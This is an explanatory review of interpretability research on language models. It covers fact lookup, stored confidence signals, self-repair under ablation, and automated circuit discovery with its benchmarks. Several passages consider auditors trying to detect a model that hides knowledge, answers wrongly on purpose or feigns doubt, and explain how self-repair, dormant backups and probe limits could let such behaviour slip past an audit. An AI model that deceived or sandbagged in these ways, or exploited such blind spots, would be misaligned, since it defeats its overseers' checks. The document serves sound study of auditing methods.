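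All of this fits a weaker version, in which the early layers mostly hash but also add some information about the sport. The team thought this version might be partly true and found it extremely hard to falsify. In one experiment, the researchers removed from each athlete's vector everything in the space spanned by the other athletes' vectors, and a neuron for baseball still worked slightly better than chance on what remained. This result gives the weaker version little support, because a shared "plays baseball" direction can survive the removal if the vectors are noisy.

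That neuron, number 6,045 in layer 5, was the clearest single part the team found. Given one baseball player and one other athlete, it responds more strongly to the baseball player 89% of the time. Replacing its output with the average raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284, which corresponds to a fall in the typical probability of the right answer from about 85% to 75%. The neuron partly amplifies a baseball signal that is already there, but it kept most of its accuracy when the team removed the directions carrying that signal from its input weights. On Wikipedia text it also fired on "External" in "External Links" and on "goal" in "goalkeeping", so "baseball neuron" is a fair description only on a list of athletes.

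### Can anyone read a memorised fact?

In the fourth post, Google DeepMind's researchers consider whether this failure was to be expected. They distinguish *macrofeatures*, general properties that many inputs share (such as "the first name is George"), from *microfeatures*, which pick out one example or a few closely related ones (such as "is Michael Jordan"). In a task of pure memorisation, the examples a model has seen don't help it with new ones, beyond showing how common each answer is, so no available macrofeature predicts the answer.

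A circuit explanation needs intermediate steps that people can interpret. In pure memorisation, according to the argument, these steps can contain only unhelpful macrofeatures or arbitrary mixtures of microfeatures. One neuron might output 3 for LeBron James, 1 for Aaron Judge and so on through the list. These values describe the neuron exactly, but only as a lookup table. The only complete explanation of the network would be the full table of names and sports, which the researcher had at the start.

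Much of this follows from the definition of pure memorisation. The weak point is the inference that the network has no readable intermediate steps because the task supplies none. A network with one neuron per athlete would memorise the list and be easy to read. Nanda and colleagues acknowledged this but thought it too wasteful for a model that stores so many facts, so their conclusion depends partly on an empirical claim about how efficiently networks store facts. Their cleanest evidence for that claim was a set of small networks trained on random labels, which they found no easier to interpret, but they left those experiments out of the write-up because the results were all negative.

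The sport task isn't pure memorisation either. A probe on the surname alone does better than an uninformed guess, and the origin of a name may be another clue. The researchers allow for such "rules of thumb" and expect the argument to apply to whatever these rules don't explain. They also don't count "plays baseball" as an intermediate step, since it is the answer itself. This is reasonable if the aim is to explain how the answer first arises. But the smooth rise in probe accuracy shows that partial answers exist partway through the lookup, and someone who only wants to know what the model has retrieved could use them.

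It may also be possible to study memorisation without finding readable steps. Goodfire's *understanding memorization via loss curvature* sorts directions in a model's weights by how much the overall loss changes when they are disturbed. Memorised content tends to lie in flat directions, where the loss changes little because few examples are affected, while general computation tends to lie in more curved ones. This would help locate memorised material, but it wouldn't explain how the model looks up any particular fact.

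The argument seems to be a fair warning about what to expect, but too strong as a proof of impossibility. Nanda and colleagues gave up after about six or seven person-months and advised others to treat the early layers as a black box that turns a name into a vector of facts. They took the result as evidence against fully reverse-engineering a model, but not against studying the later circuits that use those facts. A commenter, LawrenceC, similarly hoped that researchers might recognise a dangerous capability without understanding how the model retrieves the facts it draws on.

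### When a model forms its confidence

A model's stated confidence, such as "almost certain", could be an estimate it makes only when asked, or one it has already worked out while answering. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) set out to distinguish these "just-in-time" and "cached" accounts. Most of their experiments gave trivia questions to Gemma 3 27B, an open DeepMind model with 62 layers, which answered 77.4% of them correctly.

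Each prompt showed the model a question and its earlier answer, followed by a line break. The prompt then asked the model to choose one of ten confidence classes, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", without any reasoning. Activations at the line break can't reflect a request that comes after it, so any confidence estimate found there must have formed automatically.

The researchers computed a steering vector for confidence by subtracting the average activations on 25 low-confidence questions from those on 25 high-confidence ones. Adding the vector at the line break raised the stated confidence, and subtracting the vector lowered it, with the strongest effect at layers 21–25. Steering at the final colon, where the model produces its rating, worked best at layers 30–35. Steering at the token just after the line break had no effect.

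They then tested whether the line break carries enough information to restore a rating. Replacing the answer's tokens with averages lowered confidence to the lowest class on questions where it had been high. Restoring the original activation at the line break in layer 25 alone recovered 24.3% of the lost confidence, compared with −1.4% at the next token. Restoring the final colon in late layers recovered nearly all of it, which was bound to happen because the model's output is read from that position.

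The activation at the line break probably carries information about confidence, not just the answer from which the model later works out its confidence. When the team moved this activation from a low-confidence question into a high-confidence one, the rating fell, although the visible question and answer stayed the same. The reverse swap raised it. Swaps between questions with similar confidence, which control for the general disruption of inserting an activation from another question, changed the rating much less.

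The researchers blocked attention between chosen positions to trace part of the path from the answer to the confidence rating. In a shortened prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9, blocking attention from the line break to the answer changed about 20% of ratings, with the peak at layers 22–28. Blocking attention from the final colon to the line break changed about 21%, at layers 30–36. Blocking attention from the colon to the question and answer changed only about 10%, no more than in a control. The confidence estimate apparently reaches the colon through the line break and isn't computed afresh from the answer.

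The results for the long prompt were less clear. Cutting the direct link from the colon to the line break had no effect, probably because more than a hundred tokens in between can pass the information along. Blocking every later token's access to the answer changed 70% of ratings. Restoring access for the line break alone reduced this to 40%, a large effect that still leaves much unexplained. Some of the tokens in between come after the request for a rating, so the experiments do not rule out that the model does part of the assessment there. Kumaran and colleagues describe cached retrieval as the dominant route but not the only one.

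The stored signal contains more than a record of the probabilities the model assigned to the words of its answer. Six summaries of those probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, and the activations at the line break explained a further 38 percentage points. The second figure comes from layer 40, however, well after the layers where steering worked best. Probes also found confidence information at the token after the line break, where no intervention had any effect, so the presence of information at a position doesn't show that the model uses it.

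The pattern also held for mathematics and multiple-choice questions, and for the smaller Qwen 2.5 7B. In Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model that reasons at length before answering, patching and swapping at the line break worked, but erasing the activation there had no effect. The model's written reasoning also contains confidence information, most strongly at the end, and the model can probably use that instead.

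### What an auditor could learn about withheld knowledge

*Fact Finding* analyzed the model in finer detail than the confidence study did. It identified the head that reads off the sport, built a probe from that head's weights and narrowed the lookup to five layers, but could not explain how the neurons in those layers perform it. The confidence study did not isolate individual neurons or heads. Its interventions replace or shift the whole residual stream at a position, and it left identifying the heads that carry the signal to future work. It supports a smaller but better tested claim about where a signal sits and what changing it does.

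The probe from *Fact Finding* could help an auditor who suspects that a model knows which sport an athlete plays, even though the model says it doesn't. It could help because the model looks up the sport when it processes the athlete's name, and the lookup barely depends on the text before the name. Google DeepMind reported in its fifth post that early layers in general concentrate on recent tokens, though not exclusively. An instruction to claim ignorance might therefore leave the retrieved fact in place for the probe to find. The team didn't test this, and it used only athletes whose sport the model named correctly when asked.

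To avoid false alarms, an auditor using the probe would also have to establish first that the model recognises the athlete, because the probe always picks one of three sports, even for a name the model has never seen. Features later found in Gemma models that separate known from unknown entities are relevant to this check. The probe also detects only the kind of fact it was built to detect. Nanda and colleagues noted that without understanding the lookup mechanism, it may be hard to verify that researchers have found all the facts these layers supply. Bau Lab's *Factual Association* describes findings that editing weights away from a fact's apparent location can change the fact. For both reasons, failing to find a fact in one place is weak evidence that the model doesn't know it.

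The confidence signal would be useful in a different case, where the model gives a wrong answer on purpose. If the activations at the line break indicated that the answer was probably wrong while the model called it almost certain, the auditor would have reason to investigate. Stated and internal confidence can differ. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that probes can partly separate right answers from wrong ones on items where stated confidence is close to useless. But the auditor couldn't tell from a low internal signal whether the model has a better answer available.

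A follow-up paper, *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026), found that the signal after the answer predicts which mistakes the model can correct, while the model's visible behaviour does not. The paper studied ordinary mistakes, and a model that is hiding something might produce a different signal.

The 2026 study derived its steering vectors and confidence probes from the ratings the model gave. If a model feigned doubt while an auditor trained a detector this way, the detector would learn the feigned ratings. Training the detector on whether the model's answers are correct avoids this, but then a deliberate wrong answer counts the same as an honest mistake.

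A plain refusal is harder still, since it leaves no answer for the model to evaluate. The auditor could ask separately for a best guess and compare the model's confidence in it with the decision to refuse. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), a related study by the same first author, reports that Gemma 27B tended to decline only when its confidence in an answer fell below about 39%. A refusal despite much higher confidence in the best guess would depart from that pattern, although it could equally come from a rule about the topic or from training to be cautious.

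## Models that compensate when a part is removed

Ablation accurately measures a component's importance only if no other part of the network compensates for its removal. In GPT-2 small, backup heads compensated when Wang and colleagues removed the three Name Movers, an effect researchers call self-repair. At the time, it could have been specific to one small model and one kind of sentence, but two studies in 2023 found more cases and partly explained how it works.

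### Removing layers from Chinchilla

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model in *The Hydra Effect* (2023). They had set out to automate ablation studies, but self-repair interfered. They tested the model on 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of".

Google DeepMind researchers measured each layer's direct effect on the logit of the model's top answer. They also measured its total effect, which is how much that logit changed when they replaced the layer's output with its output on other prompts. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. It should have been at least as large, because the replacement removes the layer's own contribution and may also disrupt later layers that depend on it.

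To find out why, the researchers measured the direct effects again in the damaged model. When they removed attention layer 18 on one prompt, attention layer 20 raised the answer's logit much more than before, while the effects of the other attention layers barely changed. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads. Many of the late MLP layers lower the top answer's logit in the intact model, which the paper calls erasure, and they lowered it less when the attention layer was removed.

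At the middle layers, where these effects were strongest, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The amount of compensation there also tracked the size of the removed layer's direct effect fairly closely. For layer 23 of 32, that size accounted for 92% of the variation in how much the later layers compensated, and almost all of the compensation came from the MLP layers.

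Wang and colleagues had guessed that self-repair came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it can't rely on any one of them. But DeepMind trained its Chinchilla model without dropout and still found self-repair, so dropout isn't required, although it may have contributed in GPT-2. McGrath and colleagues conjectured that training might occasionally break components by accident and so reward robustness, but they didn't test this.

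### Two ways to hide 1.4 logits

The Hydra effect and erasure can produce the same ablation result for different reasons. Suppose head A adds 2 to the logit of the right answer, and the rest of the model, excluding a later head B, adds 3. Under the Hydra effect, B is a backup that contributes only when A is removed, whereas under erasure, B always cancels 70% of whatever A writes.

| Case | A | B | Everything else | Logit |
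|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup, intact model | 2 | 0 | 3 | 5.0 |
| Backup, A removed | 0 | 1.4 | 3 | 4.4 |
| Erasure, intact model | 2 | −1.4 | 3 | 3.6 |
| Erasure, A removed | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3.0 |

Head A writes 2 logits to the output, but removing it lowers the final logit by only 0.6, whether component B erases part of A's output or acts as its backup. If B erases part of A's output, 0.6 is a fair measure of A's net effect, and nothing has replaced A. If B is a backup, A supplied the full 2 logits in the intact model, and B supplies most of them after A is removed. The final logit alone can't distinguish the two cases, but comparing B's direct effect before and after the ablation can.

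### A head that suppresses repetition

Three months later, *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023), a project Nanda supervised, explained where some of this cancelling comes from. It studied L10 H7 in GPT-2 small, one of the two heads that make the model less likely to predict the right name in the Mary-and-John task. It found that the head does much the same thing on ordinary text, where it improves the model's predictions on average but worsens them almost as often as it improves them.

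In the phrase "All's fair in love and", earlier components raise the logit of "love" because they tend to repeat words that have already appeared. The query that L10 H7 computes at "and" reflects this prediction and matches the key at the earlier "love", so the head attends there. It then writes a vector that lowers the logit of "love", which leaves more probability for "war".

The head's weights support this description. In a simplified setting, for 95.7% of tokens in the vocabulary, a query built from the prediction of that token matched the token's own key better than any other key. When the head attended to a single token, that token was among the ten it suppressed most in 84.7% of cases.

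To measure how much of the head's behaviour copy suppression explains, the researchers stripped the head down to that function. At each position they kept only what it reads from the 5% of source tokens that the model already predicts most strongly. Of that, they kept only the part that lowers the token's own logit, and they replaced the rest with averages. They compared the resulting predictions with the original ones using KL divergence (D), which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when the two are identical:

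share explained = 1 − D(stripped-down head) / D(head removed)

"Head removed" here means replacing the head's direct contribution to the output with the average of that contribution. The share was 76.9% over a large sample of web text.

That figure depends on the measure used. The share fell to 45% when the researchers used the absolute change in the model's loss on each token, and was 82% for the net change, where gains and losses cancel. The stripped-down head also kept its real attention weights on the remaining tokens, so the test doesn't show that we can predict how strongly the head will attend to them. A stricter version, which computed the attention from the predicted tokens alone, explained 25%, or 61% after the researchers allowed for related words and fitted a correction for every token. The original procedure also preserved more than half the effect of many other late heads, which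 suggests the test is somewhat lenient.

Even so, few explanations of a language-model component had covered ordinary text. The explanation also corrected the impression from the narrow task that L10 H7 was a head for naming the wrong person. An auditor who had seen only the Mary-and-John sentences would have had no reason to expect its effect on "love and war".

Copy suppression leads to self-repair without any component detecting the damage. If a researcher removes the Name Movers, the model predicts "Mary" less strongly by layer 10. L10 H7 then attends to "Mary" less and suppresses it less, which offsets part of the loss. McDougall and colleagues measured how much the removal changed each later head's direct contribution to the logit gap, then added up the changes. L10 H7 and a similar head, L11 H10, accounted for 39% of the total.

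The backup heads, by contrast, attend less to a name that the Name Movers have copied. When the Name Movers are removed, the backup heads attend to that name more and copy it themselves. The researchers didn't find out what controls this behaviour. The direction that represents the predicted name made little difference to most backup heads, so those heads must be responding to something else in the Name Movers' output.

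### How general the effect is

Both 2023 measurements of self-repair used narrow sets of prompts. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, instead removed single heads from several model families and tested them on ordinary training text. They defined self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. In the example above, this is −0.6 − (−2) = 1.4.

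Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was incomplete on average and varied widely from one token to the next. Sometimes it exceeded the loss, so removing a helpful head raised the logit of the correct token. Because of this variation, researchers can't correct every measured effect by the same factor, such as dividing by 0.3 on the assumption that later layers restore 70%.

Part of the effect turned out to be arithmetic. It comes from LayerNorm (RMSNorm in some models), the step that divides the final vector by its overall size, here called S. A head that agrees with the other components makes the vector longer, so removing the head shrinks S to S′ and magnifies everything that remains:

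change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit − (S/S′) × direct effect

This assumes that the replacement output has no direct effect of its own and that no later component responds. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the original logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so a 2% change in length has hidden more than half of the head's contribution. Rushing and Nanda estimated that this effect averages around 30% of a head's direct effect, and described the number as only a rough indication.

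They also traced some of the erasure in MLP layers to small sets of neurons, but the sets differed between prompts. In Pythia-160M, no neuron ranked among the top ten compensating for a particular head on more than 16% of the tokens they examined. A list of compensating neurons made from one set of prompts would therefore miss many that matter on others.

Opposing components seem to be common even when nobody has intervened. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer wrote. The pattern appeared in five of seven families of open models, including DeepMind's Gemma. When the researchers hid a layer's output from the next layer, the next layer sometimes wrote in the missing direction instead of against it, most strongly in the earlier layers. GPT-2 doesn't have this pattern but does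 repair itself, so correction between neighbouring layers can't fully explain self-repair.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, go further and argue that self-repair isn't a reaction to damage. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that carried about half of the effect on the answer. They turned the signal from these neurons down in steps and then reversed it, rather than simply deleting it. Of the 81 later components they tested, 68 changed roughly in proportion to the signal, 52 of them in the direction that offsets it. A true backup should instead stay at its resting level until the signal is mostly gone and then switch on. On this account, ablation mostly reveals components that were already offsetting the signal in the intact model, much like the erasure case in the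 table.

The evidence comes mainly from one task, and the researchers chose components that write words connected with truth and falsity, so the counts are a poor guide to how common counterweights are. They also found that LayerNorm explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked, far below the earlier 30%. The two figures don't necessarily conflict, because Ahmad and colleagues swapped in activations from a closely matched statement, which need not shorten the final vector.

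### What an ablation can tell an auditor

If an auditor removes an attention head suspected of helping a model deceive its users and the deceptive answers hardly change, the head may still have helped produce them in the intact model. Other parts of the network can compensate for a removed component, so a small measured effect doesn't prove that the component is unimportant. McGrath and colleagues thought that more important components may even be more likely to show a small effect for this reason.

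The auditor might also want to disable the mechanism as a safety measure. Self-repair is then part of how the altered model behaves, rather than a measurement error. Disabling the mechanism doesn't prove that the deceptive behaviour is gone, because even if deceptive answers become rare on the test prompts, another route may still produce them on other prompts, especially since the amount of repair varies so much.

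These two purposes call for different experiments. A researcher who wants to learn what a head contributed in the intact model can hold later components at their original values during the ablation, though this also removes any legitimate influence the head has through them. Checking whether a fix works requires letting every later component respond and testing the altered model widely. For any ablation, Rushing and Nanda recommend either freezing the LayerNorm factor or avoiding zero ablation, which changes the length of the final vector most. They also suggest patching single paths instead of whole components.

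They were fairly relaxed about the search for circuits, because a few components usually matter far more than the rest, and even a large underestimate will seldom hide an important one. Nanda's team at DeepMind sounded less confident in 2025. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* lists self-repair among the reasons near-complete reverse-engineering still felt far out of reach, because "we can't get clean info from causal interventions". No new experiment supports this one-line judgement, but it fits the earlier results. A rough ranking of components can still be right when their measured effects are far off, but a full account of the computation needs accurate measurements. An audit that aims to rule something out also has little room for error, because it could overlook the one component that matters.

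A newer method helps find the overlooked components. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that a completely dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant component in every measurement of a single component in the intact model. The method therefore ablates each candidate twice, once in the intact model and once after removing the known part of the circuit, and ranks candidates by how much their effect grows.

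The researchers tested the method on GPT-2 small's Name Movers, whose backups were already known. Given one true backup and one other head at random, the method ranked the backup higher about 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. Freezing the LayerNorm factor raised the figure to 98%. When the researchers instead removed sets of three other heads that did similar damage, the method no longer found the backups, so the result depends on which heads are removed, not only on how much damage this does. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) reports a similar dependence on content in a vision model.

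The method also did better than a random choice of heads on eight other models, all tested on repeating patterns. But choosing each model's next-strongest induction heads did as well or better on three of the eight. On other parts of the GPT-2 circuit and on repeated text, the method's ranking correlated only weakly with direct measurements of repair, at about 0.12 on average. The method also needs a known set of components to remove first, which an auditor looking for an unknown problem doesn't have.

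Some circuits may have no compact backup. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of how models represent the difference between living and non-living things, reports the results of repeating its circuit search after deleting the circuit it had found. The second search recovered almost nothing in any of four models. This is more reassuring than a single ablation, but the same search could miss a backup spread over a much larger set of connections, a limitation noted in the paper.

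## Finding circuits by algorithm and checking whether they are right

Activation patching tests one component per run of the model. That was manageable for the 45 components in the Chinchilla study, but a search that starts without a shortlist needs far more runs. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024), a paper from DeepMind's interpretability team, reports that Chinchilla has 2.7 billion neuron activations for a prompt of 1,024 tokens, counting each neuron once per position. Each activation would need its own run, and averaging over 100 pairs of prompts would require 100 times as many runs.

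### Removing edges one at a time

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* addressed the researcher's labour before the amount of computing required. Its algorithm, ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), automates the repeated patching, but the researcher still chooses the behaviour, the score and how finely to divide the network.

ACDC treats the network as a graph whose edges are the connections between components. It starts at the output and works backward. At each component it takes the incoming edges one at a time and replaces what the edge carries with its value on a corrupted prompt. It then measures how far the reduced network's predictions are from the full model's, using KL divergence (D), and drops the edge for good if

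D(full model, H without the edge) − D(full model, H) < τ

where H is what remains of the graph and τ is a threshold the researcher sets. Each decision depends on which edges have already gone, and in one test the order in which ACDC tried the edges changed the result.

One of ACDC's test cases was the sentence "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small completes with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of the model's roughly 32,000 edges, all of which researchers had already found by hand. It did worse on the Mary-and-John task, where it missed the heads that make the right answer less likely. It never recovered those heads when Conmy and colleagues set it to preserve the difference between the two names' logits, and it recovered them only at very small thresholds when they used KL divergence. This could matter in an audit, because a search that scores only how well the model produces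 a harmful answer would treat a head that usually suppresses that answer as dispensable.

ACDC also still needs at least one run for every edge it considers, so it saves people's time but not much computing.

### Estimating every patch at once

Attribution patching, which Nanda proposed in 2022, replaces the separate runs with an estimate from calculus. The researcher runs the model on the clean prompt and the corrupted one, saves the activations, and computes the gradient of some output measure L, such as the loss on the right answer. The estimated effect of patching component n is

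estimate(n) = (n_corrupted − n_clean) · ∂L/∂n

with the gradient taken on the clean run. If the patch would raise an activation by 0.2 and the loss rises by 3 for each unit of that activation, the estimate is 0.6. Two forward passes and one backward pass give this figure for every component in the model. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied the same approximation to edges. Averaged over their tasks, it recovered known circuits better than the earlier methods did.

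The estimates can be inaccurate because a gradient describes the effect of a very small change, and patches can be large. Kramár and colleagues therefore used them only to rank the components, then patched the top-ranked ones to measure their actual effects. Ranking a component too high wastes one run, but a component ranked too low may never be checked. Most of the paper is about those misses, which the team traced to saturated attention and to effects that cancel out.

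An attention head saturates when it puts nearly all its weight on one token. If only that token's key changes, the token's attention weight follows a sigmoid curve, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), where x is its score relative to the other tokens. Suppose x is 10 on the clean prompt and the patch lowers it by 10. The weight falls by about 0.5, from σ(10) = 0.99995 to σ(0) = 0.5. But the curve is almost flat at 10, with a slope of 0.000045, so the gradient gives an estimated fall of only about 0.00045, which is too small by a factor of about 1,100. The head therefore ends up far down the ranking, even though the patch halves its attention to the token.

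The correction is to recompute the attention weights exactly, with the patched query or key in place, and use the gradient only for the rest of the network:

corrected estimate = Σ (new weight − old weight) × ∂L/∂weight

The sum runs over the attention weights that the patch changes. In the example, the calculation would start from the true change of −0.5. Correcting all the queries and keys in a model this way takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

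Cancellation occurs when a component's direct and indirect effects nearly offset each other, as they do under self-repair. For example, a patch might have a direct effect of 2.0 and an indirect effect of −1.8, for a total of 0.2. If the gradient-based estimate of the indirect effect is −1.99, an error of about 10%, the estimated total is 0.01, which is twenty times too small.

To catch such cases, Kramár and colleagues use a method they call GradDrop, which repeats the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the absolute values of the results. Suppose the model in the example has 12 layers and one later layer carries the whole indirect effect. Blocking that layer gives an estimate of 2.0, blocking the component's own layer gives 0, and blocking any of the other ten gives 0.01. These add up to 2.1, which the method divides by 11 (one less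 than the number of layers) to get 0.19. This is close to the true 0.2 only by coincidence, but the component now ranks high enough to be checked. In one test on Pythia-12B, two of the three largest misses that GradDrop corrected among neurons had direct effects about 5 and 12 times their total effects. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect routes.

The team called attribution patching with both corrections AtP\* and tested it on four Pythia models ranging from 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They counted the runs each method needed to find and verify the components with the largest effects. Plain attribution patching clearly beat the alternatives, which included patching components in random order, in blocks and in random subsets. The corrections improved it further. On a prompt where Pythia-12B has to name Barcelona's country, most of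 the improvement for attention heads came from the softmax correction. GradDrop helped less when the researchers averaged over many prompt pairs, because cancellation tends to depend on the particular pair.

They concluded that the approach works across this range of sizes. However, the largest model they tried is only about a sixth the size of Chinchilla, and they said they couldn't rule out different behaviour in the most advanced models. They also checked only whether the estimates ranked components correctly, not whether the estimated effects were the right size. On the Mary-and-John task, AtP\* did notably worse when they judged it by denoising instead of noising, and they had no satisfactory explanation.

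### A bound on what the search missed

The same paper also estimates how large an effect the ranking could have missed, a measure similar to an error rate. After ranking the components, the researchers patch random subsets of those outside the top group, including each component with a probability of 1% or 3%. For every component, they compare the average effect of the subsets that contain it with the average effect of those that don't. If effects roughly add up, the difference estimates that component's own effect. A statistical test then gives an upper limit θ, so a researcher can say with, for example, 99% confidence that no component outside the top 1,024 has an effect larger than θ.

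An auditor would want a statement of this form, but it covers only effects on the chosen prompts, as measured by activation patching. A dormant backup has no effect by that measure, so the test can find no problem even when the search has missed the backup. The assumption that effects add up is also weakest where components compensate for one another. The paper shows that, under a simple model of pairwise interactions, the estimate for a component is off by the inclusion probability times the sum of its interactions with all the others, which is one reason to keep the subsets small.

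### Networks with a known answer

AtP\* uses activation patching as the ground truth and approximates it with less compute. To check whether an algorithm has found the circuit the network uses, researchers need a known correct circuit to compare with. The ACDC tests mostly used circuits found by hand, and Conmy and colleagues warned that these probably include superfluous edges and lack some important ones. The Mary-and-John circuit has 1,041 edges in their version, and nobody had verified each of them.

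One way to check a circuit-finding method is to test it on a network built to have a known circuit. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presented a compiler that turns a short, readable program into the weights of a transformer. Because the researcher wrote the program, they know in advance which circuit the method should find.

Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on two such networks, one that reverses a list and one that reports what fraction of the items so far are the letter x. ACDC recovered both circuits perfectly at any threshold when it replaced activations with zeros, but did poorly when it replaced them with activations from corrupted prompts. Researchers trust zeros less on real language models, so they can't infer from success on compiled networks which settings to use elsewhere. *Tracr* concedes that compiled models lack realism and that nobody is likely to ever compile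 a full language model.

### Ranking the methods

Until 2025, researchers who proposed a new method mostly chose their own tests. *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), introduced a common set of tests: the Mary-and-John task, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and school science questions. The language models it uses range from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B.

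The benchmark defines faithfulness as

f = [m(circuit) − m(empty)] / [m(model) − m(empty)]

where m is a gap in logits between the answers to the clean and the corrupted prompt, and "empty" means the model with every component patched. A circuit that matches the full model scores 1. Because any method looks better when it may keep more of the network, Mueller and colleagues computed f for circuits containing from 0.1% to 100% of the edges. They then took the area between the resulting curve and the line f = 1. On this measure 0 is perfect, and random circuits score about 0.7.

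They also trained a small model to solve the Mary-and-John task through a circuit they had specified, so they could score each method's correctness by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen edge of the true circuit above a randomly chosen edge outside it. Random guessing would score 0.5 on average.

| Method | Distance from faithful, GPT-2 small (lower is better) | AUROC on the known circuit (higher is better) |
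|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Patching each edge exactly | 0.02 | 0.28 |
| Attribution patching, corrupted prompts | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| Attribution patching, average activations | 0.29 | 0.78 |
| Integrated gradients over inputs | 0.03 | 0.71 |
| Integrated gradients over activations | 0.03 | 0.81 |

Integrated gradients over inputs did best on average across the tasks. It is attribution patching with the gradient averaged over several points between the clean and corrupted prompts (five in this benchmark), which is another remedy for saturation. In the sigmoid example, averaging the slopes at 10, 7.5, 5, 2.5 and 0 would predict a change of −0.65. This is much closer to the true change of −0.5 than the −0.0005 predicted from the slope at 10 alone. The ranking did not include AtP\*.

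The two columns of the table rank the methods differently. Exact patching produced the most faithful circuits in GPT-2 small, yet on the known circuit it ranked true edges below false ones more often than not. Mueller and colleagues suggested that they had run it on too few examples because it is so slow, and that the effect of removing one edge may not predict the effect of removing many together. Attribution patching with average activations had the reverse pattern. The columns come from different models, so the comparison isn't clean, but it is a reason not to treat a good faithfulness score as evidence that a circuit has the right edges.

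Faithfulness also falls on harder questions. The best distance for Llama-3.1 8B was 0.01 on the Mary-and-John task and 0.18 on the more difficult science questions. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a community competition on the same benchmark, which brought mostly small gains. One team noticed that the same edge could score as helpful on one sample of prompts and harmful on another. Dropping such edges and choosing the rest more carefully lowered the GPT-2 distance from 0.03 to 0.02. But for Llama on the colour questions, which come with only 110 training examples, the team's distance was 0.45, compared with 0.09 for plain attribution patching.

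### More than one right circuit

A model can have more than one faithful circuit for the same task. Suppose two components both detect a repeated name, and the output depends on the larger of their two signals. If either component is kept and the other is set to zero, the output does not change. Each component alone is a perfectly faithful circuit, and a search will return whichever one it happens to keep.

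Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, showed that this problem does occur, at least in networks small enough for them to list every candidate explanation. Several circuits reproduced the behaviour with zero error. A single circuit also allowed several interpretations of what its parts compute, and several algorithms passed the causal tests perfectly. Large models have many more candidate explanations, but nobody can list them all to see how many fit.

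The circuit found in a language model also depends on the analyst's choices. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) separates two sources of instability: the sample of prompts, and choices of method such as how to corrupt those prompts. It measures the overlap between two circuits as the number of edges they share divided by the number that appear in either circuit. *Certified Circuits* (2026) cites this work as showing that circuits found with integrated gradients can differ substantially between runs on the same dataset. According to *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026), zeroing neurons and replacing their values with those from other prompts led to completely different conclusions about the same neurons.

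*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) tested whether such differences would change what a researcher reports. It took pairs of defensible analyses and checked whether both attributed the behaviour to the same part of the network, such as the early, middle or late layers. With circuit size held fixed, the two analyses disagreed in 27% of pairs, compared with 38% for random circuits. Without that control, the real circuits had looked less stable than random ones, because a large random circuit in this network touches all 156 components and so always yields the same claim. The searches therefore pick up something real, but two competent analysts would still disagree about even this coarse claim more than a quarter of the time.

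Researchers can report only the parts of a circuit that keep appearing when the search settings or the data change. *CIRCUS* (2026) runs a search under many settings, counts how often each edge appears, and sorts edges into a stable core, a contingent group and noise. Its tests cover models of 1 to 2 billion parameters on short factual prompts. *Certified Circuits* instead deletes random parts of the dataset many times and keeps a component only if its estimated probability of inclusion is high enough. Over 40 runs on each of 100 classes of photograph, pairs of its circuits shared an average of 97% of their combined components. The paper describes the method as stable by construction, so high overlap is expected. The overlap also doesn't show that the circuits are correct, since a procedure that returned the same wrong circuit every time would score 100%.

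*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses neural network verification tools to prove that a circuit stays faithful across a continuous range of inputs and patched values. This is a stronger guarantee than ordinary methods provide, because they check a sample. The proof covers only the range the researcher specifies.

### Information that is present but unused

A circuit claim usually goes beyond a list of edges to what the edges carry. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, tested that part on a task with an explicit formula. They trained three small transformers, each with 10 layers, to find a digit of a number N written in base B. The digit at position D is

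⌊N / B^D⌋ mod B

For N = 255, B = 16 and D = 1, the quotient is 15.94, which rounds down to the answer, 15. The networks got 99.83% of held-out cases right.

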